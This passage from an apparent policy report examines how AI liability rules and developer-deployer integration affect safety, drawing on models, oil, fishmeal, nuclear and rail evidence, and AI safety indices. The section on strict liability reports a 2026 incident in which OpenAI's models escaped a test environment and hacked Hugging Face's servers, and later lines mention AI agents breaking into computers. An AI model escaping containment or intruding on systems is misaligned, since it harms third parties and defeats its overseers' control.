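De Chiara and colleagues do not consider a single firm, so the rows for one are inferred. A company that both trains the model and sends the replies pays for the training, the checks and the damages, and it knows how much it spent on accuracy. It would therefore maximise joint profit and do at least as well as two firms under either rule.

With these numbers, a single firm trains a more accurate model than a separate developer would under either rule. But it drops the checks once their cost exceeds their benefit, which happens when the starting accuracy passes about 78%. Harmful replies then rise from roughly 4 to 13 per 1,000 uses. So in this model, integration gives the best total result but not always the safest product.

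The inference holds only if the same firm develops and operates the model. A developer that sells its own chatbot to doctors is integrated in the ordinary sense, but the doctors are still the operators and cannot see how much it spent on accuracy. If the developer bought the clinic software firm, it would employ the pharmacists, but it might still be unable to tell whether they checked carefully.

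### When making the user pay is enough

A merger is one way to deal with effort that customers cannot see, and making the effort visible is another. Hay and Spier studied in 2005 whether manufacturers should pay for harm that their customers do to others. According to De Chiara and colleagues, they concluded that making only the users liable is enough if the users can afford to pay for all the harm and can observe what the manufacturer invested in safety. Users who expect to pay for accidents will then pay more for a safer product, which gives the manufacturer a reason to make one. De Chiara and colleagues get the same result in their own model when the operator can observe accuracy.

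Reliable published tests could therefore give developers some of the same incentive to invest in safety that merging with a deployer would, at least for faults that buyers can measure, such as wrong doses.

The other condition, that users can pay in full, is often not met. Hay and Spier found that it may then be desirable to make the manufacturer cover the shortfall. In the earlier example of a $50 million disaster, the clinic software firm had only $5 million to lose, so the model maker would owe the other $45 million, an expected $900,000 a year at a 2% yearly risk. The firm would have no more reason than before to prevent the disaster, so the model maker would have to pay for the safeguard or require the firm to adopt it as a condition of access.

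### Passing the bill along

A developer that is made liable does not necessarily bear the cost. In an appendix, Tsoy considers a regulator that moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer. The developer raises its access fees to cover the expected damages, and everyone invests and earns as much as before.

The choice between holding the developer or the operator liable matters a great deal in De Chiara and colleagues' model, which differs from Tsoy's in what the firms can observe and agree on. Tsoy's deployers know how much safety work the developer has done before they negotiate, and in this version the two sides bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee, so they can account for a shift in liability in the same negotiation. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the operator can't observe the developer's effort and so can't reward it.

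In Tsoy's model, adding liability to what deployers already owe could raise or lower safety. The safety level that deployers aim for rises with the accident cost that more training can remove, multiplied by the margin the firms earn on each sale. Suppose the new liability raises the preventable cost by half and leaves the margin unchanged. With the learning rate from the earlier five-firm example (β = 1), the safety level rises by about 22%. If the developer must also pay for accidents that no amount of training can prevent, and these payments cut the margin by 40%, the safety level instead falls by about 5%, because the firms sell less and so gain less from making each sale safer. Tsoy's formulas also imply that the developer's own contribution of safety data stays the same in both cases, as long as deployers add some of their own.

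Contracts can shift liability to the customer or to the developer. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that one of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Microsoft, by contrast, promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise could also commit a developer to invest more, because it would have to pay for its own failures.

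Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* would base a whole liability system on contracts of this kind. An AI company might offer generous cover to a florist and much less to a hospital, in exchange for protection from lawsuits. The obvious difficulty is that bystanders don't sign these contracts. The essay would let the contracts provide compensation for third parties, but two firms negotiating with each other have little reason to be generous to anyone else. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) points out that a vendor's indemnity does not prevent a lawsuit and almost certainly caps what the vendor will pay.

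### Assets within reach of a court

No allocation of liability can make a firm pay more than it has. Suppose that spending $3 million cuts the chance of a $100 million loss from 10% to 5%. This prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But a deployer with $40 million in assets can lose at most $40 million, so the precaution cuts its expected payment only from $4 million to $2 million. The deployer would be spending $3 million to save $2 million, so it declines.

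If this deployer merges with a developer that also has $40 million, the merged firm has $80 million to lose. The same precaution now saves it $4 million, so it takes the precaution. The merger helps because it raises the assets at risk above $60 million, where the precaution pays for itself. Two firms with $25 million each would decline the precaution both before and after merging.

A company with $80 million could also move the risky deployment into a subsidiary with $10 million. If courts could not reach the parent's assets, the precaution would save only $500,000 and the company would drop it. Firms in some older hazardous industries do seem to have split themselves up to limit liability. If the law makes only deployers liable, an AI developer may not need a subsidiary, because licensing the model to a small customer has much the same effect. A rich developer therefore has a reason to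 leave the riskiest uses of its model to others, even though pooled assets would do the most good there.

If victims can sue both firms, $80 million is at stake even if the firms don't merge. If the firms split the damages equally, the precaution would save each of them $2 million, so neither would buy it alone, but they could profitably share the cost. Sharing it again depends on a contract that both firms can check.

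The lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to AI characters, shows why a second defendant can matter. According to Observer, the judge let claims proceed against Google as well as the company that ran the app, because the plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed technology and support. The case settled in January 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, which gives anyone bringing a new claim more reason to sue a solvent supplier.

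Pooling assets helps much less with catastrophes. If the possible loss were $100 billion, the precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the merged firm would still save only $4 million, so it would refuse to pay $5 million for the precaution. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, favours strict liability for developers in these cases, under which they would pay even if they had been careful. But Tsalidis also describes the possible damage as more than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", and the developer may be unable to absorb it either. According to Hyperdimensional, the evidence shows that liability only weakly deters such disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

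Even a firm that could pay in full might underestimate the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and show that charging them for the harm they actually cause then fails to make them careful enough. If the merged firm in the example believed that the precaution cut the risk from 4% to 2%, it would expect to save only $1.6 million and would not take the precaution. A regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm, but to set the right charge it would need to know what the developer believes. Developers would have reason to feign pessimism, because optimists are charged more. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer letting the regulator require a limited test release and then approve or withdraw the system.

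### Giving defenders a head start

Some models are useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets access first as well as who pays. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. (Gans is a different economist from Gan, whose racing models appeared earlier.) The bank repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. A developer can give the bank access first, and the bank's liability for a breach determines how hard it searches before the attacker gets access.

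Full liability is not always best, even with a head start. A bank that faces higher damages repairs more flaws, but an attacker who expects those repairs will hurry to strike first. The extra spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start reduces this problem, because the bank can make more of the repairs while the attacker does not yet have the model. In the main case Gans studies, where few flaws exist at the start, a long enough head start makes full liability the best rule. But everyone else has to wait for the model, and if the delay does much harm, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better.

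Gans compares release policies, not ownership structures, but the argument depends on someone controlling access. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can admit banks first, whether it sells them a finished product or access through an interface, but a developer that has published the weights can't. Waiting to admit other customers may cost an integrated developer more, because it delays sales of the developer's own products, while most of the benefit goes to the banks and their customers.

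### Would strict liability cause integration?

Liability might also change whether developers and deployers are the same company. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that an unlikely coalition has called for AI companies to pay when their systems "go rogue". The calls were partly a response to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, argues for treating frontier developers like keepers of wild animals, who pay for injuries even if they took care. Otherwise a victim has to prove what reasonable care in training and containing such a model would be, and the developer holds most of the evidence. OpenAI was using its own models internally, so no separate deployer could share the blame, but fault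 was no easier to prove.

Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, writes in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might have the side effect of pushing AI companies into their customers' markets. Kahn also warns that it could curtail open-source AI or fail to work.

Liability could plausibly lead a model maker to deploy its own model. Suppose the model maker must pay for every wrong dose, and careless checking at the clinic software firm exposes the model maker to $2 million a year in damages. Hiring pharmacists to check doses would prevent all of these damages and cost $0.5 million a year. The model maker would require these checks by contract if it could verify them. Otherwise, it might raise its fee by $2 million, or it might launch its own clinic product and hire the pharmacists itself, which would make patients safer. Launching its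 own product would save $1.5 million a year in total, so it would make sense if the model maker's other disadvantages in running a clinic business cost less than that.

But developers already have strong reasons to enter their customers' markets. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* predicts that competition will push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it, so labs will have to seek lasting profits in products and services built on top. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that the large AI companies are already moving into applications, and Semafor's *The mistrust of AI labs bubbles over* gives Anthropic's products for law firms and design firms as examples. Because these moves did not need strict liability, it would be hard to tell how much a strict rule had contributed if one came in and integration continued.

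The direction of the effect also depends on who pays. If developers pay regardless of what their customers do, taking over a customer's business gives them more control and little extra liability. If deployers pay, a developer that enters the medical market takes on liability it could have left to someone else. A strict rule for deployers might therefore keep developers out of dangerous markets, while a rule that made both pay would weaken both the incentive to enter and the incentive to stay out.

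### What the law currently asks of each firm

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. It uses "deployer" to mean an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, which is narrower than what economists usually mean. In the clinic example, the deployer would be the doctors' office. The clinic software firm, which sells the assistant under its own name, would be the provider of the system, and the model maker would be the provider of a general-purpose model.

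The EU AI Act requires a model maker to give firms that build on its model the technical information they need. If the model is among the most powerful, its maker must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider of the system must manage risks and document the system before selling it, while the deployer must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Under Article 25, a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. A company that builds and deploys its own model has all the duties of each role it fills.

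Compensation comes under other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software and AI systems as products and covers those that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. A contract between the two firms can settle who reimburses whom, but it cannot take away the victim's claim. Victims therefore have access to both firms' assets even if the firms have not merged. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that builds such a model into its product may have to bear the liability alone.

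Customers with contract complaints usually turn to the deployer. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a refund policy its chatbot had invented.

In the United States, who pays depends largely on state law and on courts that have not yet settled the question. California's AB 316 covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. In a civil case, these defendants may not argue that the AI acted autonomously, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains, but they can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. The law therefore removes one defense for both developers and deployers, but it does not specify how to divide damages between them.

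Courts have also allowed claims against suppliers. A federal court accepted that Workday could plausibly count as an agent of the employers that used its hiring software to screen applicants, according to Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday*. But a supplier's contract may still make the customer pay much of the cost. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior argues that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that hosts and deployers should bear a share when their own choices contributed to the harm. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, but expects ordinary negligence law to push them towards better testing.

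Federal measures have concentrated on AI agents that break into computers. In October 2026 the White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose any known incidents and help the affected organisations repair the damage, Kahn reports. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill would expose both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability for hacking. Criminal liability would be much harder for a developer to leave with its customers, because firms can pass on fines through fees or indemnities but cannot pass on prison sentences.

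## Evidence from other hazardous industries that merged or split stages

Researchers have measured what happened after oil companies, fishmeal makers, electricity utilities and railways merged or split successive stages of their work. The change in ownership usually came with a new law, a new way of setting prices or a sale to private owners, so most of these studies measure the combined effect of several changes. Some count accidents, while others look only at who did the dangerous work or how good the product was.

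### Handing over the dangerous work, or taking it back

In the liability models, a firm that faces large damages may hand its riskiest work to a company with little to lose. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for this in industries whose hazards cause disease many years after exposure, where a small company can close before its workers fall ill and sue. It linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky sectors. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) quotes Ringleb and Wiggins's estimate that the incentive to evade liability increased the number of small US corporations by roughly 20%.

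That figure only counts firms, so it doesn't show what the new firms did or whether more workers fell ill. Small firms may also have entered for ordinary market reasons, such as established producers cutting back, without anyone handing work over to them.

Brooks summarises two studies that deal more directly with safety. Barney and colleagues found that companies became more likely to split up their production as their liability for workers' exposure to hazardous materials grew. Rebitzer found that large petrochemical companies commonly left contractors to train and supervise some workers in safety, although the companies were often better placed to do so. The liability rule in that industry seems to have shifted safety work to contractors who were less able to do it.

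Stricter liability can still reduce harm overall. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental pollution releases in US states that made polluters strictly liable for hazardous waste with those in states that did not. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but this result appeared only when the analysis accounted for releases and liability laws affecting each other. Small firms, which were partly sheltered from damages, may have specialised in riskier processes. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% estimate.

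In oil shipping, companies moved the other way. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the minimum federal liability limit for a tanker from $250,000 to $10 million and let states impose greater liability. Most coastal states set no limit. Shipowners and commentators predicted that the big oil companies would leave shipping to small firms with old ships and few assets.

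Brooks tested this prediction with US Army Corps of Engineers records of domestic crude shipments from 1982 to 1996, which separate about 20 major oil companies from everyone else. The table shows selected years, and its spill figures cover all tankers and tank barges, regardless of who operated them.

| Year | Domestic crude carried by majors (%) | US tanker capacity owned by majors (%) | Number of spills | Gallons spilled (million) |
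|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 27.9 | 31 | 708 | 4.0 |
| 1989 | 28.8 | 31 | 704 | 12.0 |
| 1990 | 62.2 | 30 | 706 | 6.0 |
| 1991 | 64.4 | 31 | 648 | 0.3 |
| 1993 | 67.4 | 34 | 486 | 0.8 |
| 1996 | 66.7 | 42 | 435 | 1.4 |

The majors' share more than doubled in a year and stayed high. The amount of domestic crude that they carried by tanker rose by 114% in the United States in 1990. In the United Kingdom, where the law did not change, it rose by only 12% and then fell back.

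Brooks's explanation is that a carrier with few assets is careless, which is expensive for an oil company that may have to pay for the carrier's spills. In his numerical example, the carrier's assets cover half the damage from a spill. The oil company does better to hire the carrier than to ship the oil itself as long as it has less than a 70% chance of being held responsible for the rest. If the damage doubles, the cut-off falls to 57%. Greater damage therefore favours integration, provided that courts or the public sometimes hold the company responsible for its contractor.

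The jump is suspiciously sharp, though. President Bush signed the Act in August 1990, yet the majors' share for the whole of 1990 was more than twice their 1989 share. Some companies may have acted early, since states had begun changing their own laws in 1989. But the majors' share of the tanker fleet barely moved until 1993. Unless part of the change comes from how the records identify the operator, the majors must have carried the extra oil by using their own ships more or by running ships that belonged to others. Brooks found a similar jump using a different list of companies but the same records.

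Brooks reports that tankers and barges spilled an average of 3.7 million gallons a year from 1982 to 1988 and 0.8 million a year from 1991 to 1996. We can't attribute this drop to integration, because nobody has split the spills by type of operator and the law changed other things too. It required double hulls on oil vessels by 2010, and the major oil companies began to inspect hired ships much more thoroughly. Exxon was also already integrated when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, since its subsidiary Exxon Shipping ran its tankers.

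Some companies did try to distance themselves from the risk. Ashland sold its Great Lakes tankers, and Texaco took its name off its fleet. Exxon moved its shipping into a subsidiary called Sea-River but denied doing so to avoid liability. Domestic shipments are also only part of the trade, since foreign independent tankers carried 70% of US oil imports, according to Jin and Kite-Powell (1999).

The oil and disease studies reach opposite conclusions, and one plausible reason is the visibility of the harm. An oil slick is easy to see and the ship that caused it is usually still there, whereas an occupational disease appears decades later, when the employer may be gone. An AI agent's break-in to a hospital's computers resembles a spill if investigators can trace it to a model. The harm from an assistant that gives many patients slightly bad advice for years is more like the disease. Heavier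 liability might therefore lead developers to take over deployments that risk visible, traceable harm and leave those that risk slow, less visible harm to small firms. This is a guess based on two industries that differ in many other ways.

Brooks also describes a Washington State case in which the court allowed that Standard Oil could be liable for an independent contractor's negligence. This was largely because the company had given the contractor safety manuals, which the court took as a sign of control. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a developer that leaves deployment to others could increase its liability by giving deployers detailed safety instructions, and might prefer to give them fewer.

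### Buying the boats to get fresher fish

The most careful study of integration and quality concerns fishmeal, which farmers use mainly as animal feed. *Vertical Integration, Supplier Behavior, and Quality Upgrading among Exporters* (Hansman, Hjort and colleagues, 2020) covers Peru's industry from 2009 to 2016, using records on 37 firms with 94 plants and on 741 steel fishing boats that the firms were allowed to own. Boats changed hands 310 times, including 103 sales from independent owners to fishmeal firms and 32 in the other direction.

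High-grade fishmeal requires fresh fish, but a plant can weigh a catch on delivery and has no practical way to measure its freshness. Plants typically pay independent boats by weight, which rewards captains for packing the hold tightly and staying out longer. This is an example of the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Many fishmeal firms instead pay the crews of their own boats mainly a fixed wage.

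Hansman and colleagues found that Peruvian fishmeal firms bought boats when the price gap between high-grade and low-grade fishmeal widened. To rule out other causes, they used changes in the gap that came from fishing quotas in other countries, which the firms could not control. Firms did not buy more boats when the average price of fishmeal rose, so they apparently wanted to improve quality and not just get more fish.

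Satellite tracking let the researchers compare the same boat delivering to the same plant under different owners. When the plant's owner also owned the boat, the boat brought in less fish but kept it fresher. High-grade fishmeal was a larger share of output at plants that relied more on their own boats, even when bad weather or a local shortage of independent boats had forced them to. One company's managing director estimated that about 80% of its output was high grade and that the figure would be about 95% if all its fish came from its own boats.

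This is good evidence that common ownership can improve quality that a buyer cannot see. But customers paid more for that quality, which is why the firms integrated. The result therefore applies fairly well to the accuracy of the clinic assistant, which doctors' offices value, but hardly at all to a filter that protects strangers from someone with a stolen login. The fishmeal firms were also buying their suppliers, so the AI equivalent is a deployer that buys a developer, as Databricks did with MosaicML, rather than a developer that launches its own app.

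Independent boats often supplied the same plant repeatedly, but these long relationships did not improve the fishmeal as ownership did. Wanting repeat customers may therefore not be enough to make a model maker invest in hidden quality. However, the plants mixed fish from several boats in each batch and could not tell whose catch had spoiled it, whereas a clinic software firm that uses a single model can trace at least some errors to that model.

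More information might have made some of the purchases unnecessary. Peru's regulator tracked every boat by satellite but did not let the plants see the tracks of independent boats. With that data, a plant could have written a contract that rewarded short trips. Similarly, published safety tests could let deployers write contracts that reward developers for safer models.

A boat owned by a firm took better care of the fish only when it was delivering to that firm. When it supplied another firm, it behaved like an independent boat. A captain can treat each trip differently, but a developer that trains one model and sells it to everybody also gives outside deployers the benefit of careful training. The developer could still favor its own product by keeping a better version of the model for itself, or by giving outside deployers weaker filters or slower help with incidents.

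Hidden effort can also be a reason to keep stages separate. Hansman and colleagues cite work by Woodruff on Mexican shoemakers, who were less likely to own shops in parts of the trade where the shopkeeper's effort was important and hard to write into a contract. This fits Grossman and Hart's theory that an employee has less reason to invest than an owner. If the safety of the clinic assistant depends mostly on the clinic software firm's knowledge of its patients, the Mexican result may be a better guide than the Peruvian one.

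### When an unplanned shutdown costs money

Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had both generated electricity and delivered it to customers, at prices that regulators set to cover their costs. The new owners sold power at wholesale market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales.

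In a summary of the research, Hausman reports that unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at nuclear reactors that were sold, relative to those that were not. Some policymakers had feared that profit-seeking owners would cut corners on safety. The sold reactors also produced much more electricity, an increase that earlier work by Davis and Wolfram put at 10 percentage points.

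Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor became more expensive for its owner. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so a company selling at market prices loses a large profit every day the reactor is idle. A price-regulated utility had less to lose. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) explains that such a firm earns a return on its invested capital, not on how efficiently it operates, so it may neglect operations. Better maintenance prevents both accidents and lost output, and the new owners had more reason to pay for it.

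The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect lost statistical significance when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The safest reading is that the sales did not visibly make reactors more dangerous, which was the original fear.

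For the question of integration, the larger weakness is that each sale both separated the reactor from the business that delivered the power and replaced regulated prices with market prices. Hausman attributes the improvement to the change in prices. A utility that kept its reactor but began selling the power at market prices might have improved just as much, so the study is mainly evidence about the effect of pricing.

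Under the multitask theory, strong rewards for sales could draw effort away from safety. At the reactors, however, safety was no worse, and perhaps better, when the reward for output was stronger, because a malfunction stops a reactor from earning. An AI developer that charges by use would likewise lose sales at once if a safety failure took its model offline, whereas one that had licensed the model for a flat annual fee might lose nothing until the renewal. But a model can recommend a wrong dose, or help someone attack a hospital that is not a customer, without any servers shutting down. After most harm to outsiders, a developer keeps earning unless someone orders it to stop.

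Hausman stresses that the explanation for the nuclear result relies on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that the result might not hold under weaker rules. US AI developers face no oversight that direct. The safety audits in the White House accord are much weaker than an inspector's power to shut down a reactor, and the directive that interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 concerned exports.

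Hausman also warns that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, because no future profits depend on them. AI models are retired much sooner than reactors. A developer has little commercial reason to fix a version it will retire in three months, except to protect its reputation. Publishers of open-weight models may have even less reason, although people can keep using old copies for years.

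### Passing information between track and trains

In oil shipping and nuclear power, most of the danger comes from one stage, so what matters is mainly who owns that stage. Railways are more like AI in this respect, because some of the danger comes from how two stages interact. A damaged wheel can break a rail, and a faulty signal can send a well-driven train into another one.

From April 1994 the British government split British Rail, which had run both the main-line track and the trains, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, examined almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003, along with the most important train accidents that killed nobody. British Rail's accident rates had been falling for 27 years, and Evans projected that decline forward. The privatised railway had fewer accidents of every class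 than projected, but more deaths in collisions and derailments, because of one very severe accident at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe.

The projection is the weak point, since nobody knows whether British Rail would have kept improving at the same pace. Fatal train accidents are also so rare that a change in risk takes a long time to show up. An update, *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020), counted twelve calendar years in a row without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun, and estimated the average rate at 0.17 a year by 2019, or about one every six years. At that rate, even a doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for a decade or more.

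The limited evidence from other countries is similar. OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Evans also wrote, covers Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and the European Union as well as Britain. It found few relevant studies, and none of the available results showed that restructuring had harmed safety. However, not all of the reforms separated track from trains, and governments that restructured their railways generally also put substantially more resources into safety regulation. The finding therefore applies to reform with a stronger regulator, not to separation alone.

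The OECD report lists two good reasons people had to worry about separation before the results were in: nobody might clearly own a duty that once belonged to a single organisation, and safety-critical information might get lost between companies. The same could happen in AI. For instance, AWS might notice a fault in Claude on Amazon Bedrock that only Anthropic can repair by retraining. The British experience suggests that separate companies can manage these risks, at least when a regulator watches how they do it and the technology is old enough for everyone to know what information matters. AI developers are still finding out what their models can do, so a contract is less likely to list the right things to report.

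The OECD report also mentions the risk that established railways might protect their markets by calling new entrants unsafe or withholding the experience they need to become safe. An AI developer that sells its own clinic product could do the same to the clinic software firm. It would then be hard to tell a sincere refusal on safety grounds from an attempt to remove a competitor.

A single company can coordinate better than separate ones, even where separation does no visible harm to safety. Hansman and colleagues cite research by Forbes and Lederman, who found fewer delays and cancellations on routes that airlines managed themselves. This result concerns punctuality rather than safety, but punctuality depends on many people reacting quickly to the same problem. Stopping an attack made through a stolen clinic login also requires speed, so a developer that runs its own product may have an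 advantage.

The railway figures also show that a simple comparison of integrated and separated systems can mislead. Freight railways in the United States mostly own the track they run on. From 2002 to 2006, 32.6 people died on US railways for every 100 million kilometres that trains travelled, compared with 5.2 in Britain, excluding trespassers and suicides. Most of the gap comes from level crossings, which accounted for 29.0 of the American deaths and 2.1 of the British ones. Without them, the rates are 3.6 and 3.1. Integrated and separate AI developers may likewise differ mainly in who uses their models and for what.

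Deciding what to count is another problem. The OECD review uses accidents rather than near misses, because a rise in reported near misses may mean only that people have become more willing to report them. AI has few confirmed disasters, so researchers have to rely on incident reports. A developer that monitors its own product closely could easily report more incidents than one that leaves monitoring to its customers, and so look less safe.

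### Insurance and copying

Insurance made it easier for separate oil carriers to survive the 1990 Act. Mutual associations of shipowners insured about 97% of tanker owners. They threatened to stop covering voyages to the United States, but in 1991 they settled for a surcharge of 32 cents per registered ton per voyage. Brooks calculates that passing the surcharge on in full would have raised refiners' costs by no more than about 2%. The associations also set each member's premium partly by its reputation and the age of its ships, which gave even a small carrier some financial reason to be careful.

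An insured deployer can pay for harm that its own assets would not cover, so insurance can partly replace a merger that pools two firms' assets. This could plausibly happen for ordinary errors such as wrong doses, once insurers have seen enough claims to set a price, but insurers have no past losses from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In the nuclear study, Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown either, and had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of fires and unplanned power changes.

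None of these industries has anything like an open-weight release. An oil company that distrusts a carrier can stop giving it oil, and a fishmeal firm that sells a boat no longer has it. The number of ships, boats or reactors stays the same when the owner changes, and a regulator can find them all. Published weights can be copied any number of times. The studies are therefore most useful for comparing a developer's own product with paid access or cloud hosting, where somebody can still cut off the supply.

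## Comparisons of AI developers by safety effort and ownership structure

Two organisations regularly score AI developers, one on their safety practices and the other on how much they disclose. We can group the developers by how far they control deployment and compare the groups' scores. However, neither organisation designed its index to compare ownership structures, and neither scores firms that only deploy other companies' models.

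### Scores for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its area grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

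The table also shows two items from the index that come closer to measuring safety work itself. One is the number of papers each company published between 2023 and May 2026 on preventing extreme harm from AI. The other is the result on AIR-Bench, a Stanford University test of how often a model refuses requests it should refuse under regulations or company policies.

| Developer | Release of its models | Overall score | Safety papers | Requests properly refused (%) |
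|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hosted | 2.66 | 46 | 86 |
| xAI | Hosted, except for old weights | 0.65 | 0 | 77 |
| OpenAI | Best model hosted, some weights public | 2.28 | 28 | 93 |
| Google DeepMind | Best model hosted, some weights public | 2.01 | 40 | 77 |
| Meta | Best model hosted, some weights public | 1.32 | 9 | No result |
| Alibaba | Best model hosted, some weights public | 0.87 | 4 | 86 |
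| Z.ai | Weights of best model public | 0.88 | 0 | 94 |
| DeepSeek | Weights of best model public | 0.47 | 0 | 78 |
| Mistral | Weights of best model public | 0.33 | 0 | 40 |

The three developers that publish the weights of their best models have an average score of 0.56, compared with 1.62 for the four mixed companies and 1.66 for the two that mainly host their own models. Chance alone would rarely produce an average as low as the open-weight group's, since only three of the 84 possible groups of three from these nine companies average 0.56 or less.

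But companies with closed flagship models differ from those with open ones in much more than deployment. All five American companies keep their best models closed, so there is no American open-weight developer to compare them with. Their scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread nearly twice as wide as the gap between the two groups. A small comparison is possible among Chinese companies. Alibaba, which keeps its best model closed, scores 0.87, while Z.ai and DeepSeek, which publish theirs, score 0.88 and 0.47.

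On the refusal test, Z.ai's open-weight model came first and Mistral's came last by a wide margin. A developer that releases its model's weights can apparently still train the model to be cautious. However, the Future of Life Institute found nothing in Z.ai's release to stop someone from retraining the model to remove that caution. The same amount of safety training may therefore protect the public less when the weights are available to anyone.

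### Disclosure and changes over time

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures only what companies disclose. Its latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Their average score is 41 out of 100, down 17 points from the year before. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, came first with 95, the highest score in any edition. xAI and Midjourney, which host their own models, came last with 14 each.

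Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Neither company changed how it released its main models during that period. Meta published the weights of its main models, and OpenAI kept its flagships closed.

The choice of model also affects which group a company belongs to. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists an open-weight model each for Meta and Alibaba and a hosted one for Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's index lists hosted models for Meta and Alibaba and an open-weight one for Mistral.

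Meta's switch to a hosted flagship model in 2026 is the closest case to a before-and-after test. Its grade from the Future of Life Institute rose from D to D+, and its rank from sixth to fourth. But the improvement is hard to attribute to hosting, because Meta also reshuffled its leadership and deadlines under new American and European laws were approaching. Its safety framework also became less strict in one respect. The earlier version required Meta to stop developing a model that crossed the most serious danger threshold, while the new one lets it continue with precautions.

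### How the criteria treat different kinds of release

Companies largely decide what evidence the graders see. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The average score is 1.83 for the five companies that answered its questionnaire and 0.58 for the four that did not. This gap is wider than the one between companies with closed flagship models and those with open ones. Part of it comes from the scoring rules, which count answering the questionnaire as an indicator.

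Some of the indicators depend on who deploys the model. One covers protection against retraining that removes safeguards, and a company that hosts its own model can provide this much more easily than one that has published the weights. Others favour open release. The privacy indicator gives credit for letting customers run the model on their own machines, and public weights count as a form of deep access under the indicator for supporting outside research. Because the graders decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, nobody can calculate the net effect on the scores.

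The incident record probably makes open-weight developers look safer than they are. The entries for DeepSeek and Mistral concern leaks from and attacks on the companies' own systems. None involves harm done with a downloaded copy of a model, which would be much harder to trace to the developer than harm from a hosted product such as ChatGPT.

### Staff, money and computing power

Very little of this evidence measures investment directly. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how many people were in them. The institute also left out spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

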